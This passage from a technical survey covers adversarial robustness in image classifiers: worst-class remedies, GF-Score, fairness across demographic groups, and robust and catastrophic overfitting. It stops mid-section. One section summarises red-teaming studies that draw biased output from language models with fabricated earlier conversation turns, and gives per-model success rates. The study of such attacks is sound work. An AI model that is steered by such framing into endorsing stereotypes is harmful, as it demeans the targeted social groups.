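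This approach usually sets class weights from the training images, which can give the extra weight to the wrong class. Jin and colleagues found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on training images may not be the worst on test images. FRL and a similar method, FAAL, made the per-class accuracies on training and test images agree even less.

A second approach varies the perturbation size ε by class. CFA measures each class's robust accuracy on validation images during training and uses it to adjust that class's ε. BAT also adjusts attack strength by class.

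Other methods train directly for the worst class, by minimising $\max_k R_k$. WAT treats this as a game between the trainer and an opponent who sets the class weights. After each round, the opponent moves weight towards the classes with high losses. CODAT, the method of Zhi and colleagues, limits how far the weights can move away from equality. With $K$ classes, the worst weights inside the limit η have an exact formula:

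$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{V}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right), \qquad \text{training loss} = \bar R+\sqrt{\eta V}$$

$\bar R$ is the average of the class losses and $V$ is their variance across classes, not between retrained models. Suppose the losses are 0.3 for cars, 0.9 for lorries, 1.1 for cyclists and 1.7 for pedestrians, and η is 0.25. Then $\bar R$ is 1 and $V$ is 0.25. The weights become 0.075, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.425, and the training loss rises from 1 to 1.25. Pedestrians now have the largest weight, but the other classes still contribute to the loss.

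Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss based on the robust confusion matrix. For every pair of classes, this matrix records the share of attacked images of one class that the network assigns to the other. The errors for a class add up to its robust error, and the largest such total is the worst-class error. Jin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the worst-class error for new data. This limit depends partly on the matrix's spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and the penalty applies to this norm.

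An error count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves every answer the same. The penalty therefore measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. It gives more weight to the types of confusion that most affect the norm, so a common error, such as mistaking cats for dogs, can be weighted more heavily than a rare one.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack before and after each remedy. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances the loss on clean images against the loss under attack. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

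| Remedy | Compared with | Source | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL (reweighting) | Adversarial training | Zhi and colleagues | 47.0% → 46.1% | 18.8% → 26.4% |
| FRL | TRADES | Jin and colleagues | 52.5% → 50.0% | 23.2% → 35.4% |
| FRL | TRADES with AWP | Jin and colleagues | 56.2% → 46.5% | 25.8% → 27.7% |
| CFA (per-class ε) | Adversarial training | Jin and colleagues | 47.4% → 50.1% | 12.9% → 24.4% |
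| BAT (per-class attack strength) | Adversarial training | Zhi and colleagues | 47.0% → 44.9% | 18.8% → 21.9% |
| WAT (worst class) | Adversarial training | Zhi and colleagues | 47.0% → 46.8% | 18.8% → 30.9% |
| WAT | TRADES | Jin and colleagues | 49.1% → 46.2% | 20.7% → 30.7% |
| CODAT (limited weights) | Adversarial training | Zhi and colleagues | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% |
| Confusion penalty | TRADES | Jin and colleagues | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% |
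| Confusion penalty | TRADES with AWP | Jin and colleagues | 56.2% → 54.7% | 25.8% → 37.0% |

In most of these tests, robust accuracy rose by between 8 and 14 points for the worst class and fell by less than 3 points on average. Average robust accuracy rose with CFA and in one of the confusion-penalty tests. The penalty was applied during two further epochs of training on a finished network, so some of the rise in that test may come from the extra training. Some methods also reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 83.8% to 80.1% with WAT and to 80.6% with CODAT.

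A remedy's effect can change with the starting network or the dataset. When Jin and colleagues applied FRL to the strongest starting network, it lowered average robust accuracy by nearly 10 points and raised the worst class's by only 2. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, BAT roughly halved both figures, from 47.3% to 24.6% on average and from 31.9% to 15.8% for the worst class. Developers should therefore test a remedy on the model and data they plan to use before relying on its published gains. Even with the best remedy in the table, the network misclassified 63% of the attacked images in its worst class.

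### GF-Score and certification without attacks

GF-Score estimates the robustness of each class from the model's ordinary outputs, without the computation that strong attacks need. Shah and colleagues built it by splitting an existing measure, the GREAT Score, by class. The score for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}$$

where $p_j$ is the model's output for class $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the output is 0.8 for the correct class and 0.3 for the runner-up, the score is about 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero. The score is meant to be a guaranteed minimum for the overall length of any perturbation that could change the answer. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it can't be compared directly with an ε that limits each pixel.

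Averaging $g$ over the images of one class gives that class's score. Shah and colleagues then compute four summaries:

- The gap between the best and worst class.
- The score of the worst class.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is zero when all classes score the same.
- The mean class score minus a penalty proportional to the gap.

They applied the method to 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other 4. Two of the ImageNet models had at least one class with a score of 0.000, despite positive average scores.

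Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. That is true of the gap between classes, but their table shows the opposite for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores all have Gini coefficients below 0.15, while the five with the lowest average scores all have coefficients above 0.19. The weakest class also scores higher in each of the top five models than in any of the bottom five.

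The gap also depends on how confident a model's outputs are. The CIFAR-10 models with the smallest and largest gaps (0.111 and 0.435) have almost the same published robust accuracy (73.7% and 72.9%), but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. A model with low-confidence outputs gets low scores for every class, which limits the gap between them.

To make scores more comparable, Shah and colleagues rescale each model's raw outputs with a number called the temperature. They choose the temperature that makes the models' scores best match their ranking by clean accuracy, so this step needs no attacks either. On CIFAR-10, rescaling raised the correlation between the scores and the ranking by robust accuracy from 0.66 to 0.87. This step assumes that models with higher clean accuracy are also more robust, which Shah and colleagues say may not hold across very different architectures.

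Rescaling raises a more serious problem for the guarantee. It leaves all the model's answers unchanged, so the perturbation needed to alter them stays the same size. But it lowered one model's average score from 0.488 to 0.304 and raised another's from 0.105 to 0.173. The score therefore can't be a valid minimum for that size at every temperature, and choosing a temperature to match a ranking doesn't show that the score is valid at that temperature.

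The guarantee also assumes that images from a generative model resemble real data closely enough. GF-Score is therefore most useful as a low-compute way to find weak classes, which the evaluator can then attack directly.

### Robustness across groups of people

A class is the answer a model is supposed to give, whereas a demographic group is defined by a characteristic of the people in the data, which the model may never receive as an input. A model can be equally robust for every class and still fail more often for one group, so evaluators have to split the results by group as well.

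Rivas and Frank studied men and women in Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models did not receive sex as an input. The attack could change six numerical fields, including age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table gives the results for a small neural network, averaged over three seeds. The gaps are men's rates minus women's, in percentage points.

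| Training | Gap in positive predictions, no attack | Gap in positive predictions, attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Gap in true-positive rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 24.2 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 18.3 | 18.9 | 74.2% | 9.9 |
| Adversarial with parity limit | 10.0 | 9.6 | 71.1% | −9.8 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The true-positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies.

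The attack widened the gap in positive predictions between men and women by 5.6 points after ordinary training, but by only 0.6 points after adversarial training. Adversarial training left the original gap of about 18 points almost unchanged. To reduce it, Rivas and Frank limited the difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women during training. This roughly halved the gap under attack but lowered balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, or by 4.6 points for logistic regression.

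The limit also reversed the gap in true-positive rates, so that the network identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. The standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Most of the change came from fewer positive predictions for men. Without an attack, their rate fell by 6.4 points, while women's rose by 1.8.

A model can make positive predictions at the same rate for two groups but have very different error rates for them. Suppose half of the people in each group are high earners, and the model classifies everyone correctly in the first group and everyone incorrectly in the second. It would label 50% of each group as high earners, but its true-positive rate would be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

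The attack in this experiment was designed to cause wrong predictions of any kind. One designed to widen the gap between men and women might do more damage. The results also come from one dataset, and some of the permitted changes, such as a different age, would be hard for a real applicant to make. Tampering with training data can also affect groups unequally. In *FIDA* (2026), the success of a backdoor in a face model differed across five racial groups.

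### Drawing biased output from language models

Language models can refuse a prejudiced request but comply when someone rephrases it. Biased output here means a reply that supports a stereotyped or demeaning claim about a social group, which is unrelated to statistical bias. A model can resist such requests better when they are about some groups than others.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) used adversarial prompts to test how well models resist giving biased responses, with another language model as the judge. No model was fully robust. Biases about age, disability and combinations of characteristics were among the most prominent. Newer models were slightly safer than older ones, while models adapted for medicine tended to be less safe than their general-purpose counterparts. Size alone was a poor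 guide to safety, since some small models did better than larger ones.

*CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) compared direct questions with attacks on 11 models. The attacks used invented conversations in which the model appeared to have already made a biased claim. One version presented the conversation as separate turns, and the other as a single message. The questions covered 112 social groups in six categories. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of replies that the main judge considered biased, averaged over the categories.

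| Model | Direct question | Separate turns | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.3% | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.9% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 7.7% | 46.3% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16.5% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 31.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.6% | 77.1% | 72.5% |

A low rate of biased replies to direct questions did not reliably indicate resistance to attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave biased replies to direct questions a third as often as GPT-4o mini, but did worse under both attacks. DeepSeek-V2's rate barely changed under attack, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the model often gave long, vague replies, which the judges tended to mark as unbiased. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current systems.

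Claims about national origin drew the most biased output. Rates were generally lower for race, religion and sexual orientation. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest this may be because developers monitor those subjects more closely.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-4o mini, the single-message attack raised the rate from 17.5% to 40.8% according to the main judge, but only from 7.1% to 12.0% according to Granite Guardian, a model that IBM built to detect harmful text. Granite Guardian agreed with human raters little more than expected by chance, though the human raters agreed only moderately with one another. The rate also depends on the counting rule. For GPT-4o mini, it rises to 49.7% if success with either version of the attack counts, because the attacker then has two attempts.

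### Small groups and chance

The worst result among many small groups will usually look bad even if all the groups are equally well protected. Suppose a model has a true robust accuracy of 50% for each of 50 groups, and the evaluator tests 20 people from each. The standard error for one group is about 11 percentage points. The chance that at least one group scores 25% or less is about 65%, and the chance that at least one scores 75% or more is the same. The evaluator could easily report a gap of 50 points between the best and worst groups when there is no true difference.

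*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an attack that altered photographs of celebrities so that AI models would mistake one person for another, and compares its success rates by race. The attack succeeded 62% of the time between white celebrities and 62% between South Asian ones, but at most 29% of the time in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. The comparison included three white, three Black and two South Asian people, so any difference could come from those individuals' faces or photographs. The South Asian figure rests on two pairings, one in each direction. The paper warns that the racial groups are too small for meaningful conclusions.

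Published worst-class results have the same problem. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. Zhi and colleagues report that CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack on this dataset from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.2% to 5.4% and 0.6% to 7.0%, mostly overlap.

Jin and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst class of Tiny-ImageNet from 0% to 4%, but the dataset has 50 labelled test images per class, so the gain is two images. A class with no correct answers out of 50 could have a true accuracy of nearly 6%, yet the usual standard error would be zero, wrongly implying certainty. Evaluators should use an interval designed for small counts, such as the Wilson interval.

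The CIFAR-10 gaps are much larger than chance would produce. Each class has 1,000 test images, and the 95% interval for the 21.2% accuracy on cats is about 19% to 24%, far below the 71.9% for ships. But differences of one or two points between remedies, such as 30.9% for WAT and 32.3% for CODAT, could easily come from the choice of test images or the training seed.

Reports of worst-group results should give the number of people or images in each group and a confidence interval for each result. An evaluator who compares ten groups can use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, which keeps the chance that at least one interval misses its true value to about 5%. For a group of 20 people with a measured accuracy of 50%, such an interval extends about 31 points in each direction, so the evaluator would need more data before calling the group weak or safe. With enough data, the evaluator can also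 identify the worst group on one half and measure that group again on the other half, which removes the bias from selecting a group that may have scored worst partly by chance.

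## Robustness that declines late in training

A robust accuracy score describes one checkpoint, and an earlier checkpoint from the same run may score several points higher. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, while the network keeps improving against attacks on its training images. This gradual decline is called robust overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes it from the sudden collapse that can occur in training against a one-step attack.

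*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) is the standard demonstration. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 with ε = 8/255, and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the later epochs took a lot of computation.

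Robust test error also rose late in training on other datasets, from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though it fluctuated widely in the last epochs. Lowering the learning rate gradually made the rise smoother but didn't prevent it, and the lowest error was higher than with abrupt cuts.

### What the curves show

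During adversarial training, an engineer can plot error on training images and on held-out images, each with and without an attack. After the first cut in the learning rate, error on attacked training images keeps falling, while error on attacked held-out images dips briefly and then climbs. The growing gap between these two curves indicates robust overfitting.

This decline is hard to detect from clean accuracy curves. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared the most robust checkpoint of an 18-layer network with the final one. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 52.6% to 44.9%.

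Accuracy under attack can fall without a fall in clean accuracy, because the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer can shrink without affecting its answer to the original image. Suppose this perturbation is 10/255 for some image at epoch 100 and 6/255 at epoch 200. The network still classifies the original correctly, but an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255 can now succeed. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found a similar difference in networks that had memorised wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack rose sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly.

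### Early stopping and other remedies

Yu and colleagues found that early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score, mainly reduces variance. Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with several common remedies for overfitting, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. This network is smaller than the one that reached 43.2%, so its errors are higher.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
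|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Adding unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the final figure is the test error of the checkpoint selected using validation images. None of the other remedies ended with a lower error. Strong penalties hindered training throughout, and weak ones did not prevent the late decline in robustness.

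Later methods have done better than early stopping. Dong, Xu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's prediction for each image close to a running average of its earlier predictions. This reduced the drop in PGD-10 accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 7.7 points to 1.0. Under AutoAttack, their last checkpoint scored 49.6%, compared with 47.7% for the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training.

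### Choosing and reporting a checkpoint

Pan's protocol is an example of early stopping in adversarial training. The developer attacks the validation images after every epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for this. With 49,000 training images and PGD-10 for both training and validation, the validation attacks add about 2% to the computation. These attacks should use the same ε, number of steps and random seed every time. To measure the late decline as well, the developer continues to the planned end of training, attacks both the best and final checkpoints on the test images, and reports clean and robust accuracy for each.

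Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint shows what a training recipe can achieve and how much that result depends on stopping at the right time.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error makes that error look lower than it really is, and the same applies to validation error. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true robust error of 47%. On 10,000 test images, each measured error has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the chance errors were independent, the lowest of the 50 would average about 1.1 points below the true error, or about 3.5 points below it on 1,000 validation images. Checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the checkpoint chosen on validation images had a test error only 0.2 points above the lowest in the run.

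Sometimes a network's robustness fluctuates between epochs. In training with added unlabelled images, robust test error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If ten checkpoints varied by chance around that average, the best would reach about 40.4%, close to the reported low of 40.2%. This spread is too large to come from the choice of test images, so some checkpoints really were better and worth saving. But the 6.9-point gap between the lowest error and the final average mostly reflects these fluctuations, as Rice and colleagues point out, and is weak evidence of a steady decline.

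Inconsistent checkpoint selection can also make a training method look like an advance. The published robust error of TRADES, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint chosen by its test score. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6%. They also chose a checkpoint from plain adversarial training by test score, and its error was 42.3% with the same type of network and the same 20-step attack. Comparing the early TRADES checkpoint with the end of plain training, where the error was 51.4%, would show an improvement of about 8 points, all of it due to the choice of checkpoint.

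Early stopping also involves a tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy, because the most robust checkpoint is often not the one with the highest clean accuracy.

### Competing explanations

Any explanation has to account for why ordinary training rarely shows a comparable decline and why the decline is slight or absent when ε is small.

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorised labels. A label that gives one class a probability of 1 is too confident for an image near the boundary between two classes, because a small perturbation can make the image ambiguous. Late in training, the network memorises these hard images with their overconfident labels. As evidence, the researchers trained two networks from different seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the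 images and not from one training run. This doesn't show that memorising the hard images causes the decline, though the success of the penalty against overconfidence makes that explanation more plausible.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training makes many labels wrong. The attack can change what a picture shows, but the training program keeps the old label. If only nine in ten attacked cat pictures still look like cats, labelling them all "cat" makes 10% of the labels wrong.

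They tested this by attacking 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then training a network on the results with no further attacks. With a large ε, such as 16/255, test error rose late in training. It didn't rise when the network was trained on the original images or on images with random noise, even at 80/255. The decline therefore doesn't require attacks that change at every step, and altering the images isn't enough to cause it. But an attack differs from random noise in more than its effect on the correct label, because it also pushes images towards particular wrong classes.

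A small study of human viewers provides some independent support. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of CIFAR-10 images after AutoAttack alters them with ε = 8/255. The attack targeted their most robust network, and earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so the share of wrong labels may be lower when training a weaker network.

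The label-noise account also predicts that error will eventually fall again, as it can when ordinary networks train for long enough on wrong labels. Dong, Liu and Shang observed this in a fairly large network after about 1,000 epochs, five times the usual number. A medium-sized network kept getting worse after its best point, and a small one improved throughout training.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that the network discards features shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help it tell cars and lorries from animals. But wheels on a car also raise the score for "lorry", which the training loss penalises. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has fewer other features to use when an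 attack disturbs those.

To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class, averaged over the attacked images of that class. They compared these lists of contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. For ten classes, the highest possible total is 90. In an 18-layer network, the total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. With ε = 2/255, there was no significant difference between the two checkpoints. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that training with a large enough ε removes shared features even though those features would improve robust accuracy. The network measurements show a correlation, which would also appear if memorisation caused both declines.

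Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. Each predicts that less confident labels should help, and each can explain the weaker effect at small ε. Tests with larger perturbations might distinguish them, because the label-noise account predicts more wrong labels as ε grows. Wei and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped by 5.3 points after peaking with ε = 8/255, 4.6 with 12/255 and 3.2 with 16/255. They argue that a network trained with a very large ε learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose. But all three networks lost between 10% and 12% of their peak robust accuracy, so the smaller drops may only reflect lower peaks.

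*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the adversarial training objective itself and reports that a reformulated objective eliminates it. The experiment with fixed attacked images suggests this explanation is incomplete, because ordinary training produced a similar decline. The question is still open, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites several recent attempts to explain robust generalisation through the stability and dynamics of training.

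### More data and larger networks

The late decline nearly disappears with enough training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated extra training images with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so the method needed no new photographs. The table gives robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack for networks trained for 400 epochs.

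| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7% | 46.5% | 9.2 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 57.0% | 50.0% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9% | 63.7% | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.7% | 64.5% | 0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.4% | 65.2% | 0.1 |

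With 500,000 or more generated images, the drop from the best checkpoint to the final one was smaller than the standard error of about 0.5 points. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, the best checkpoint came at epoch 2,358 and scored 68.43%, compared with 68.39% for the final one. Longer training helped in this setting, whereas without generated images the best checkpoint came before epoch 90, even in an 800-epoch run.

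Each epoch used 50,000 images, typically 30% original and 70% generated, whatever the size of the generated collection, so a larger collection meant fewer repeats of each generated image. Over 400 epochs, each one appeared about 140 times in a collection of 100,000 and 14 times in a collection of 1 million. That fits the idea that memorisation drives the decline. Image quality may also have contributed, because Wang and colleagues selected the million images from 5 million by keeping those an ordinary classifier scored highest. Dong, Liu and Shang had found that robust overfitting fades when several models classify the training images confidently.

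Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached lower robust error but still got worse late in training at every width they tried. More recently, Bartoldson and colleagues trained large networks on up to 300 million generated images, almost all of them seen only once, and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, about where human accuracy levelled off in their study.

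Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call generated data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their results suggest that other remedies add less when training already uses generated data. One such remedy, IKL, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 55.3% to 57.2% without generated images, but only from 67.3% to 67.8% with 20 million. Huang and colleagues' own method trains the classifier's internal representations to resemble those of a diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 71.3% to 72.0%. These scores don't measure how far each network's robustness had fallen from its peak.

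*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Under black-box attacks, a tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more. The study included only finished models, trained in many different ways, so it is little help in predicting whether robustness will decline during an adversarial training run.

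*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging (combining the weights from many training steps) only partly remedy. It also notes that compact networks are usually much less robust than large ones trained in the same way. Wang and colleagues kept early stopping as their default even with plentiful generated data, because it made almost no difference in that case and prevented a loss of about 9 points when data were scarce.

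## Robustness that collapses suddenly during training

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to many-step attacks in a network trained against a one-step attack. Accuracy under these attacks can fall from about 45% to almost zero within one epoch while the usual training logs look normal. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline.

### Why engineers train against one-step attacks

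Training against one-step attacks takes less computation than training against multi-step ones. FGSM training needs two forward and backward passes per batch, including the one that updates the weights, while training against seven-step PGD needs eight. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 105 seconds for seven-step PGD, close to the expected factor of four. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods under identical settings and reports that 100 epochs took 33 minutes with FGSM and 116 minutes with PGD.

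Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as useless against stronger attacks. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if the attack started from a random point in the permitted region instead of the original image. They also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting". The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts.

| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
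|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Original image, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random point, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.9% | 40.4% |

The two collapsed networks were as accurate on clean images as the robust ones. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell. This preserved most of the robustness, but clean accuracy was 14 to 15 points lower because training ended so soon.

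The collapse still appears with a random start if training continues for long enough, as Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*. In Pan and Yao's 100-epoch runs, random-start training averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three seeds. The standard deviation for most other methods was below 1 point. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that the collapse also occurs when training uses a one-step version of the DeepFool attack instead of FGSM.

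### The collapse at finer time resolution

Pan trained with plain FGSM, which starts from the original image. Validation accuracy under PGD-10, measured once per epoch (every 383 batches), fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, with no consistent sign beforehand. In three runs with different seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often, every 25 batches. The steep part of the fall in robustness took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy kept rising throughout.

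FGSM, the attack used in training, had begun to fail before the collapse. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of a PGD attack. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. It dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and was zero by the end of the collapse. FGSM was no longer finding damaging changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones.

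The images became vulnerable at different times. Of the validation images that resisted PGD-10 at first, 16% lost that resistance at least 100 batches before the median image did. In most of these images, the correct class had only a small lead over the runner-up. In a second run with another seed, images lost resistance in a similar order (correlation 0.48).

### How weak attacks misreport a collapsed network

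Testing a collapsed network with a weak attack can make it look more robust than it did before the collapse. Pan also tested the FGSM network with a three-step PGD attack that moved each pixel value by 2/255 per step. As accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed, accuracy under the three-step attack rose to 86%. This is gradient masking. The loss had become so flat near each image that the three-step attack stalled, while PGD-10 still found changes that fooled the network.

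The size of the test perturbation can mislead in the same way. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed FGSM network at several perturbation sizes. Its accuracy under one-step FGSM was 38% at ε = 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, but under PGD it was at most 0.2% at every size tested. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, because every change permitted at 3/255 is also permitted at 5/255. A rise therefore shows that the attack is missing damaging changes, and checking for one takes only a few one-step attacks.

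Even a ten-step attack such as PGD-10 may miss a collapse. One collapsed checkpoint in Pan's experiments had a validation accuracy of 43.2% under PGD-10 but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, three networks trained with a method called ELLE averaged 50.7% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack, they averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two networks near 47% and one near 3% would give those AutoAttack figures, so one of the three had probably collapsed without PGD-10 detecting it.

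### The weight-drift explanation

Pan proposes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss but destroys robustness. Training would then have almost no gradient to push the weights back.

To test this, Pan compared the current weights $w$ with their exponential moving average $\bar w$. After every batch, the average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. Many training programs already keep such an average because it often performs better than the current weights. Pan then tested networks along the straight line between the two:

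$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w)$$

The network has the averaged weights at $\alpha = 0$ and the current weights at $\alpha = 1$. Pan interpolated between the two for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and generated new attacks on the training images at every point on the line. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along each line. In the pairs from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond $\alpha = 0.6$.

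The averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan attributes this to random drift, whose errors accumulate in the current weights but partly cancel in the average.

A 7.5% change in the loss may matter more than it seems. The training protocol uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes. With the protocol's setting and the usual formula, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30. If the loss is around 1.9, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the gap between those values. The training loss therefore does vary along the line, though much less than robustness does.

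The random-drift part of the explanation is also weaker than the measurements. Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually pulls the averaged weights along. But Pan ran the interpolation on plain FGSM, where the assumption of random drift fails, rather than on the training method the remedy was designed for. In the benchmark's published runs, the averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights did, 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check. A nearly flat loss also doesn't explain why the weights leave, only why they don't return.

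Other explanations focus on what the collapsed network has learned. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fixed perturbation size lets the network reduce its loss only at the points the attack reaches, which would explain the jump in accuracy between 3/255 and 5/255. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the training perturbation as the trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. This fits the finding that a collapsed network is sometimes more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. Both accounts are compatible with weight drift because they describe how the network behaves after the collapse, not how its weights changed.

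### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan turned the explanation into a remedy called a guard. It uses the validation attack that the protocol already runs to choose a checkpoint, so it adds almost no computation:

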